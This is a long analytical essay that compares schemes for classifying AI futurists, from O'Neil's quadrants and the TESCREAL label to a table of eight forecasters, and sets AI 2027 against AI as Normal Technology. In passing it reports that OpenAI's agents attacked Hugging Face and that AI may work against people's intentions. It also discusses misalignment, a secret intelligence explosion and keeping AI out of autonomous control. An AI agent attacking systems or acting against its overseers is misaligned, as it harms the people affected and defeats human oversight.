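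Alexander was angriest about a passage on the "average person". O'Neil wrote that, for such a person, there is no difference between the singularity that people in quadrants 1 and 2 imagine and a world where automated decisions consistently put that person on the losing side. Alexander replied that the average person would certainly notice being dead, or the end of poverty and disease. He is right that either outcome would matter if it happened, whether or not O'Neil believes it will.

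The best defense of the passage is that O'Neil was writing about power. She says that someone a machine keeps in "wage slavery" has little reason to care whether the machine is superintelligent. That is plausible if the singularity leaves ordinary people alive, poor and under someone else's control. The argument fails if the singularity brings extinction, which most worries people in quadrant 2, or the abundance that people in quadrant 1 hope for.

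Alexander ended with a classification of his own, which divides futurists into "shining examples" and "terrible warnings". His main example of the second group is Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who in 1733 published a novel of letters from the 1990s. In the novel, the twentieth century has no new technology, and the letter writers mostly complain about Catholics. The comparison is funny, and it makes a serious point about forecasters who can see only the quarrels of their own time. But Alexander had just criticized O'Neil for inventing psychological explanations of other people's opinions, and he did the same when he guessed, without evidence, that she decides whether to support medical technology by asking whether "gross male nerds" support it.

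### What we can learn from who holds a view

Both writers would have done better to separate two questions: whether a view is true, and why so many people have heard of it.

Suppose a reader gives some claim about AI a 30 percent chance of being true. A disinterested expert then endorses it. If this expert would endorse it 60 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false, the reader's probability should rise to

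(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

Now suppose the only person to endorse the claim is an investor who stands to profit if people believe it, and who would endorse it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. The probability rises only to about 33 percent. The investor's interest makes the endorsement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely. The endorsement would lower the probability only if the investor were more likely to endorse false claims than true ones.

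Likewise, the fact that most people who hold a view are rich white men is evidence against it only if such men are more likely to hold it when it is false. O'Neil offers a reason to think they might be, at least for some claims. She describes an "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system that works for me must be good. A person who has never been refused a loan by a computer may not think to ask who gets refused. This is a reasonable prediction about what a group will overlook, and we can check it by seeing whether its members discuss the subject. But the blind spot gives us no reason to think they are wrong about how fast computers will improve.

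O'Neil's approach is more useful for explaining which views get attention. Google, IBM, Ford and the US Department of Defense all employed futurists when she wrote, and she thought that data science institutes hired few people from quadrant 4 because their complaints got in the way of commercial goals. If experts are evenly divided on a question but sponsors invite three believers to speak for every skeptic, audiences will see a 75 percent majority that doesn't exist among experts. Someone who knows how the sponsors choose speakers should discount that majority, but remember that half of the experts are believers.

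Similar caution applies to research on the divide itself. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, co-wrote a study of it and is affiliated with Google DeepMind. That affiliation is a good reason to examine the study's methods closely, but not enough to judge the study without examining them.

### Whether the quadrants became allies

Alexander thought O'Neil had invented the conflict between the groups. He compared people who study superintelligence and people who study biased software to climate scientists who study flooded cities and those who study hurricanes. The scientists have different skills, but most worry about both problems. He reported that the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI spent plenty of time on algorithmic bias, though its organizers mainly cared about the far future, and that every participant signed principles covering both subjects. He also mentioned Jed McCaleb, the founder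 of a Bitcoin exchange, who gave $500,000 to Yudkowsky's institute. He concluded that people in all four quadrants were either allies or the same people.

The donation shows a friendly connection between quadrants 2 and 3, but O'Neil's complaint was that everyone else ignored quadrant 4. The conference is better evidence, but one conference in 2017 could show only that some people were willing to cooperate.

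By 2023 there was a conflict over whether to focus on AI's present risks or its future ones. *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. Two years later Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, told a conference in Lisbon that we don't need a machine that kills us in ten years to know that AI is killing us already, through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her with approval and calls the year's talk of existential risk "speculative ideology".

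Researchers quarrel much less in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. They had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the concerns of both. They then assigned each paper to one of four modes, so this too is a four-part scheme built on two axes, though it sorts papers rather than people.

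Of the papers whose full text they could get, 95.4 percent were "disengaged". Another 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 tried to discredit the other field. Ethics papers were more often confrontational, while safety papers more often coexisted with the other field or tried to connect with it.

The word "disengaged" is harsher than the measurement justifies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who tests loan software for racial bias has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence, and most of these papers show only that the researchers were working on something else.

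Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, so the fields could become more separate if a few people left.

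The same data offer Alexander some support, because 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A single keyword is weak evidence that an author cares about a subject, but the overlap suggests that the fields are less separate than the collaboration figure implies.

The main accusation against safety researchers is that they distract people from present harms. As Roytburg and Miller explain it, worrying about an unlikely catastrophe postpones justice for people whom AI is hurting now. They also describe the complaint that ethics researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without giving engineers anything specific enough to build.

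*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate problems. Attention to those problems had not fallen as such talk spread, and in some cases it had grown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms.

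That is good evidence about individual readers, but not about how a foundation divides its grants or how a legislature uses its time. Money a foundation spends on one subject can't also be spent on the other, whereas a person can worry about both without worrying less about either. Rising attention to both subjects doesn't rule out competition, since attention to present harms might have risen faster without it.

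So Alexander was right that the two concerns are compatible. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms. But "allies" was too optimistic a description of how people actually behaved. Most researchers in the two fields have been strangers to each other, and some of the best-known people on each side have been opponents.

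### The TESCREAL bundle

Some critics have gone further than O'Neil and grouped futurists by where their ideas came from. The best-known attempt is TESCREAL, an acronym that Émile Torres coined while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres wrote, explains the seven ideologies it stands for:

- **Transhumanism** is the project of using technology to improve human beings, possibly until they are no longer human.
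- **Extropianism** was the first organized transhumanist movement.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that a singularity will play an essential part in bringing about a technological utopia.
- **Cosmism** adds uploaded minds and the re-engineering of space and time.
- **Rationalism** is the movement that grew up around LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism** applies similar methods to doing good.
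- **Longtermism** makes the welfare of people in the far future a leading moral priority.

Torres argues that these movements share ancestors, members and a vision of the future in which trillions of "posthumans" spread through space. On this view, AGI is the most direct way to get there, so people who expect AGI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible disagree only about whether the plan will work. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits but doesn't think this fully explains why companies are trying to build AGI.

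The funding is the strongest part of this case. According to Truthdig, Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and co-founded two organizations that study or campaign about existential risk. Musk warned that AI was like "summoning the demon" and then helped start OpenAI. A scheme that sorted people only by how worried they were would put these men on the opposite side from the companies they helped create. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses the TESCREAL label, argues that fear of an apocalypse has made such people want to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it.

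In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that the label can reveal assumptions people don't notice they share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. But both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice at once that Republicans and Democrats both think citizens should vote for their leaders.

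Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the assumptions behind it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres's definitions make this mistake easy. In Truthdig, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies in the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to" more than one of them. Seven yes-or-no answers have 128 possible combinations. The first definition requires at least four ideologies, so 64 combinations qualify. The second requires at least two, so 120 qualify, and "linked to" is a weaker condition than "endorses". Someone who reads LessWrong and donates money for malaria nets on an effective altruist's advice might be a TESCREAList by the second definition without having any opinion about space.

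Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But we don't usually reject ideas because they have bad origins. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and correlation is still a useful measure.

The best answer to this is that ancestry matters when the old attitudes survive. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, claims that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups. But anyone who wants to establish this has to study present-day people and products, and once they have done so, the history adds little to the proof. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, mentions another of the paper's arguments, that nobody can build a safe system whose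 applications are "undefined". The strength of that argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's intellectual ancestry or on whether he is right about anything else.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe AI might drive us extinct within 30 years. That seems mostly right, though people can also disagree about whether a posthuman future would be worth having. The two sides can also favor similar policies. Brennan notes that Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

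### Comparisons with religion

Yudkowsky's 2007 complaint about "apocalyptism" was partly that people called the singularity a religion for geeks, and they still do. Torres calls transhumanism a secular religion that atheists invented to replace the one they had lost. It offers eternal life and a kind of resurrection for people who freeze their bodies, and its followers intend to build their own God. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) repeats a popular name for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks". *The Singularity Prophets*, in Current Affairs, compares the case for worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

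The resemblance is real, and Brennan's answer is a little too easy. Brennan writes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if this makes a community a religion, then religion is fine. But Torres pointed to immortality and an all-powerful being, which are much more specific than wanting a better world.

A prediction can sound like scripture and still be correct. People who warned about the hole in the ozone layer also foretold disaster and said how we could be saved, and they were right. If the religious comparison is about more than style, we should expect believers to keep their faith when a predicted date passes, reinterpret contrary evidence, and avoid claims that could fail. Some futurists do all of these things. Others publish probabilities and change them when new measurements come in, as the AI Futures Project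 did twice in 2026. The comparison therefore has to be made one writer at a time.

Pascal's wager is a more precise charge, because it describes an argument, and some people in quadrant 2 have made such arguments. O'Neil quotes a calculation from Bostrom's institute in which reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is worth as much as 10²⁰ human lives. That requires about 10⁴⁰ future lives, and most of us should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on such a number. But someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone doesn't need so large a number. A 10 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths, counting only people alive now. We can dispute the 10 percent, but that is a dispute about evidence.

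### Studies of stories about AI

Other researchers study futurists' writing rather than their ancestry. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two corporate essays that divide history into ages and make AGI the next one. This makes AGI seem like a product of history, although particular companies and investors decided to pursue it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how companies and investors use uncertain futures to justify present sacrifices. Andreessen, for example, says that delaying an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder.

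Studies like these are good at finding hidden choices. If an essay presents AGI as inevitable, its readers are less likely to ask whether anyone should build it. But a company can have a commercial reason to call something inevitable and still be right that it will happen.

Critics usually leave their own side out of their classifications, but *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) includes it. The paper compares three texts: one by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future it presents as something to hope for or fear, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and how much people can change the outcome. They concluded that all three texts treat the future as more or less fixed, even though DAIR explicitly rejects that idea.

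One text per camp is a small sample, and the conclusion seems too strong. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, each text describes what will happen *unless* people act, whether by halting AI, leaving markets alone, or giving power to marginalized communities. A doctor who says a patient will die without an operation isn't a fatalist. Still, comparing the camps on these questions is much more informative than asking the questions only of the author's opponents.

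### When defenders draw finer distinctions

Futurists tend to answer such criticism by saying the critic has attacked the wrong claim. Alexander told O'Neil that she had criticized the wrong singularity, and Brennan told Torres that effective altruists needn't be transhumanists. The defender is often right, and the critic should then start again with a claim that somebody actually holds.

This defense can be too convenient, though. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that the meaning of AGI is "elusive and contested" and that its definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions. If futurists use a word in many ways, a critic can hardly avoid choosing a meaning that some of them reject. Alexander's own definition of the singularity differs from those of several people he was defending.

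David Karpf describes an especially slippery version in *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*. He says professional techno-optimists tell a cheerful story about the future, then reply to critics that it was only a scenario. Karpf calls such a scenario a prediction "clad in fake mustache and jaunty hat." The distinction between scenarios and predictions is useful, but people can abuse it. One sign of abuse is advice that makes sense only if the story is likely to come true, such as a recommendation to abolish regulations because prosperity is on its way. A writer who gives such advice has made a prediction and should defend it.

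Defenders who say that a critic has misidentified their claim should therefore state it correctly and answer the strongest objection to it. Alexander did the first when he told O'Neil what he thought a singularity was, but he gave no argument that there would be one.

### Three questions to ask of a scheme

*Are the axes about beliefs or about believers?* One can test this by imagining a person who keeps the same opinions but becomes rich or poor, or changes jobs. If that person would move to another box, the scheme is at least partly about believers. Musk would move in O'Neil's scheme. Sorting believers is legitimate in a study of money and influence, but it doesn't support conclusions about the future.

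Critics who address beliefs can be proved wrong, which is a virtue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments that AI threatens our existence and points out that, if the challenge succeeds, the case for longtermism is weaker too. That argument doesn't depend on how wealthy longtermists are. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* also made the factual claim that after 60 years there was still no sign of AI improving itself or working strategically against people's intentions. Within a year, METR had found that AI was probably speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both count against the claim as written, though neither proves that a catastrophe is coming.

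*Does the author examine their own category as critically as the others?* O'Neil advises readers to "follow the money" in quadrant 3, but says only that her own quadrant, quadrant 4, has no money. She mentions its members' sex, race and sexuality, which makes them seem more trustworthy, while similar details make the people in quadrant 1 seem less so. She could have asked what people in quadrant 4 tend to overlook, or what they gain by being alarmed.

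Karpf does somewhat better with a four-part scheme that sorts writing about the future into punditry, professional techno-optimism, warnings and science fiction. He comes from the environmental movement, so warnings are his own tradition, and he calls the people who issue them Cassandras. He judges techno-optimists largely by their incentives, since he thinks they get paid to tell wealthy people what they want to hear. He treats Cassandras more kindly, judging them mainly by their evidence. He admits, though, that a warning can be hard to tell from a moral panic and can provide cover for "heinous political schemes".

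*Would the members accept their description?* They don't have to like it, but they should recognize the beliefs it attributes to them. Yudkowsky would not accept O'Neil's account of people who worry about a small probability, because he thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. But Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, perhaps as a joke.

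Members of a category have less authority on their motives than on their beliefs. O'Neil could be right that a bank pays its futurist for optimism because optimism is good for business, even if the futurist sincerely denies it. But she would need evidence, such as what happened to the bank's last futurist who gave it bad news.

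## A worked classification of eight current positions

The table below classifies eight positions by what their holders have said. Most of these people appeared earlier in this report. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who share a position, are computer scientists at Princeton. Ramez Naam is a futurist and science-fiction writer.

The letters are Sandberg's, with A meaning accelerating change and C meaning an intelligence explosion. "Not stated" means that the statements used for that row don't settle the question. The 2026 dates in LeCun's entries are those of the publications that report his views.

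| Position | Sense of "singularity" | Threshold and date | Speed | Continuity | Expected outcome | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A (2024) | AGI in 2029, singularity in 2045 (Oct 2024) | A millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045 (2024–25) | Exponential, no jump (Oct 2024) | Good overall (Mar 2025) | Declined to sign the call for a pause (2023) |
| Yudkowsky | C (2007) | Strong self-improvement, which nobody can date (2008) | Weeks or hours (2008) | Sudden, with one project far ahead (2008) | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence (Sept 2025) | Halt (Sept 2025) |
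| Kokotajlo | C (Nov 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Nov 2026) | Rapid once AI fully automates AI research (Nov 2025) | Continuous (Nov 2025) | Very bad if companies carry on as they are (Nov 2026) | Industry-wide pause, then an international agreement (Nov 2026) |
| Amodei | C (Jan 2026) | AI that builds its own successor, possibly by 2027 or early 2028 (Jan 2026) | Not stated (Jan 2026) | Smooth (Jan 2026) | Cures for most major diseases, with a serious risk of disaster (Sept 2026) | Slow the pace, partly by law (Nov 2026) |
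| Narayanan and Kapoor | None expected (Nov 2025) | Strong AGI, date not stated (Nov 2025) | Gradual, year by year (Nov 2025) | No discontinuity (Narayanan, Sept 2026) | Growth like that from electricity or the internet (Nov 2025) | Audits and transparency (Nov 2025); rules for closed-loop self-improvement (Narayanan, Sept 2026) |
| LeCun | None expected (Mar 2024) | Human-level AI from a new design, date not stated (2026) | Not stated (2026) | Gradual (Mar 2024) | No chance of doom (2026) | Opposed California's AI safety bill (2024) |
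| Naam | C rejected, short of a breakthrough (Sept 2026) | Broad superintelligence, date not stated (Sept 2026) | Very rapid, but no runaway (Sept 2026) | No sudden explosion soon (Sept 2026) | Not stated (Sept 2026) | AI companies should publish their internal data (Nov 2026) |
| Gebru | Not stated (2024) | Not stated (2024) | Not stated (2024) | Not stated (2024) | Systems that harm marginalized groups (2024) | Build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI (2024) |

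Some rows are less current than others. Yudkowsky's policy entry is recent, but his speed entry is eighteen years old, and he might not say "hours" today.

### Three hard entries

**Amodei's date.** Amodei has written a great deal about the near future without giving a median date. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to January 26. Amodei says AI's feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own, in a passage quoted by the blogger Glenn Lockwood. That wording is compatible with giving it only a 20 percent chance, so it isn't a median estimate.

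In another passage, Amodei gives a higher probability but a vaguer date. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that the critical period for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is very likely to fall within the next several years. Quartz explains the phrase as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. That is a different threshold, and Amodei mentions it while arguing for keeping advanced chips away from China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that AI is advancing at a lightning pace, but his evidence comes from the past four years, when models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

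The table uses the passage about self-building AI because it is closest to Kokotajlo's threshold. The word "possibly" is kept because, without it, the two men would seem to agree on a forecast that only Kokotajlo has made.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam divides self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, it works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. Type 5 is a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. Naam sees real progress on Types 1 and 2, and he expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually. But he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he doubts that Type 5 will happen without a major conceptual breakthrough.

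Naam also thinks narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is now arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics, where machines can check their own answers. Superintelligence, as most people use the word, covers nearly every field, so this view isn't evidence that he believes in a singularity. He should be classified as rejecting meaning C for now and leaving the date of broad superintelligence open.

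Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, explains why cases like Naam's are common. He divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world are each imminent. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Naam accepts much of the direction but rejects the speed, and a yes-or-no column can't record that.

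In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo's team in the magazine Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for strong AGI, but said they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

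Their definition and prediction together imply no strong AGI before about 2075. That date belongs in a note, marked as the classifier's inference, rather than in the table, because they also consider the end of the road to strong AGI too distant to foresee, and people often reject a consequence of their own statements once somebody points it out.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The most instructive comparison in the table is of Kokotajlo with Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two teams have worked unusually hard to find out where they differ. Both published their main statements in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows. The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

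"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. The paper objects to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The journalist Derek Thompson lists the disruptions that this view accepts as normal for a new technology: bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a period of chaos about safety before regulators catch up, and an arms race between attackers and defenders.

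"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI, predicts its foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. A classifier should keep these three parts separate, because the AI 2027 team accepts the description. In Asterisk, both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it within a decade.

**The mechanisms.** Both teams also agree that automating part of AI research will speed it up only moderately, because whatever people still do will hold up the rest. Suppose a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does a share *p* of them *s* times as fast as people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

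1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI works 100 times as fast as people and does 70 percent of the tasks in a project, the project goes 3.3 times as fast. At 90 percent it goes 9.2 times as fast, and automating the last 10 percent raises that to 100 times.

Kokotajlo's team expects AI to do that last tenth, so they think progress will be continuous but will accelerate dramatically once AI does it. Narayanan expects people to keep some of the work. In a September 2026 note, he argued that anybody who understands a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task can hand it to AI, and that people will be left with the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. He therefore predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a discontinuity.

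This can't be the whole case for normality. If people keep a tenth of the work, research could still go nine times as fast, and few of us would call that normal. Narayanan and Kapoor also need obstacles outside the laboratory, and they point to some. They think that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so nobody can produce it just by scaling up models in a laboratory. It would take long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace. They argue that a better design can't remove such obstacles, because the design doesn't cause them.

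The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic". Kokotajlo's team expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and expects the resulting models to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant.

One reader of the joint essay usefully narrowed the dispute by asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor think it extremely unlikely that AI will learn to handle complicated travel bookings from ten examples instead of 10,000. If it could, the need for real-world experience would be a much smaller obstacle. For now, Naam points out, even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do.

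**The evidence for AI 2027.** Kokotajlo's team relies mainly on trends, and he has moved his dates in both directions. His median for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and 2030 by November 2025, after which it started to fall. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from five and a half months to four. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need.

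Another reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. A threefold cut saves log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which is about six months at four months per doubling. Roughly a third of the change therefore came from his impression of one model.

After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. One assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speedup from automation, and puts the arrival by about the end of 2027. The arrival forecast therefore doesn't depend on a runaway loop, although what they expect afterward does. Another method extends the productivity gains that employees report and gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories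 that match METR's estimate. These dates roughly agree, but several of the methods use the same few months of data from one company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

**The evidence for normality.** Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of earlier technologies and on what happens in workplaces. Narayanan's favorite precedent is software. In 2025 many people expected software output to soar and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, since people who use the same models tend to have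 the same ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on AI being disappointing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns that readers who moved toward their view because GPT-5 was a letdown may have misunderstood that view.

In September, Narayanan listed the steps from delegating tasks to AI, through faster progress, to an intelligence explosion, and denied that any step implies the next. METR's report two months later bears on the step from delegation to faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If both figures are right, automation has sped up progress, but by much less than it raised productivity,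 which is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan's bottlenecks. The figure of 12 is probably too high, since it comes from informal polls and interviews, and the figure of 1.9 is based on benchmark scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor measure of useful work.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers better evidence for their side. He looked at the research tasks that AI companies actually give their models. The models succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap because experts finish familiar tasks faster than the general programmers whose times it uses, but it expected a factor of ten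 at most.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take only 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October.

But the 16-minute horizon depends on requiring 80 percent success. By October, OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, to nearly half, so at a 50 percent standard their horizon was roughly two hours. Success at long tasks was growing quickly while reliability at short ones was not.

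The dispute is partly about which standard matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rare errors to keep AI out of jobs where mistakes are costly, so their argument depends on the reliability figure. A laboratory that wants to speed up its own research can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, if someone can identify it. Naam's data are therefore strong evidence about the use of AI in hospitals and banks, but somewhat weaker evidence about its use in Anthropic's research.

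**What they agree on.** The joint essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where several of the participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both teams thought AI might match or beat human experts on all the usual benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. So neither outcome would help much in deciding between their views. They also agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet.

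Their agreement on policy was broader than the table suggests:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers, companies or government decisions.
- Independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
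- Governments need more technical experts of their own.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, could be catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is one of several ways people can control AI. Kokotajlo's team expects the other ways to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it considers alignment essential.

Some of the shared predictions have since come into question. In November 2025 everyone involved thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later Kokotajlo's team gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Everyone had also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Naam notes that by September 2026 OpenAI had reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes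 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The prediction now looks shaky, although mathematics is unusually easy to check and may not count as science.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan may still be closer on policy than their labels suggest. Kokotajlo wants a pause before AI takes over AI research. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck keeps people in control, and he would rather regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement than limit computing power. Both would put a legal barrier at nearly the same point, but they disagree about how close we are to it.

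### Belief crossed with worry

Suppose a classifier keeps only O'Neil's two questions from the table. "Worried" here means expecting serious harm from AI or asking for safeguards against it.

| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a singularity** | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Amodei |
| **Doesn't expect one** | LeCun | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The classification puts Kurzweil and Yudkowsky where O'Neil put them in 2017. The worst result is the box that holds Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Amodei, who disagree about almost everything the table recorded, so none of them could fairly represent the group to a legislator. Yudkowsky says nobody can give a date, while Kokotajlo names a year. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, and the other two expect a continuous climb. Yudkowsky also wants a halt, which Amodei calls undesirable. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to stop,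 and has just published what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes as a five-part plan for legislation.

Narayanan and Kapoor only narrowly fit their category. They ask for safeguards and call some possible developments catastrophic, but their forecast isn't alarming. If we judged worry by forecasts instead of policy proposals, they would be in the same category as LeCun.

Naam and Gebru don't fit any category, because Naam's row has no entry for outcome and Gebru's has none for whether a singularity will come. Placing them anyway would create two more mismatched groups. Gebru would join Narayanan and Kapoor, although she wants researchers to stop trying to build AGI and they want AI to spread through the economy. Naam would presumably join LeCun, who thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, while Naam expects today's AI to keep improving faster than nearly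 any other technology has.

### Arrival date crossed with speed

The positions in the same table group differently when classified by when AI arrives and how quickly the world changes afterward. Here "early" means AI at or near human level by 2030, and "fast" means a transformed world within ten years after that.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Kokotajlo, Amodei | Kurzweil |
| **Late** | Nobody | Narayanan and Kapoor |

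Yudkowsky, LeCun, Naam and Gebru give no date, so four of the eight positions have no box in this grid, compared with two in the other. This separates Yudkowsky from Kokotajlo, whose fears most resemble his.

Only Kokotajlo and Amodei share a box both times, and that depends on a generous reading of Amodei. He gives his date only as a possibility, and the classifier has to infer his speed from his hope that AI will cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Moving the speed cutoff from ten years to twenty would add Kurzweil, who puts the singularity sixteen years after AGI.

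Positions differ most within the box for early and slow views. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at METR, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about extinction now expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. Some think it will add perhaps half a percentage point to economic growth. They would be in the same box as Kurzweil, who expects people to become a million times more intelligent.

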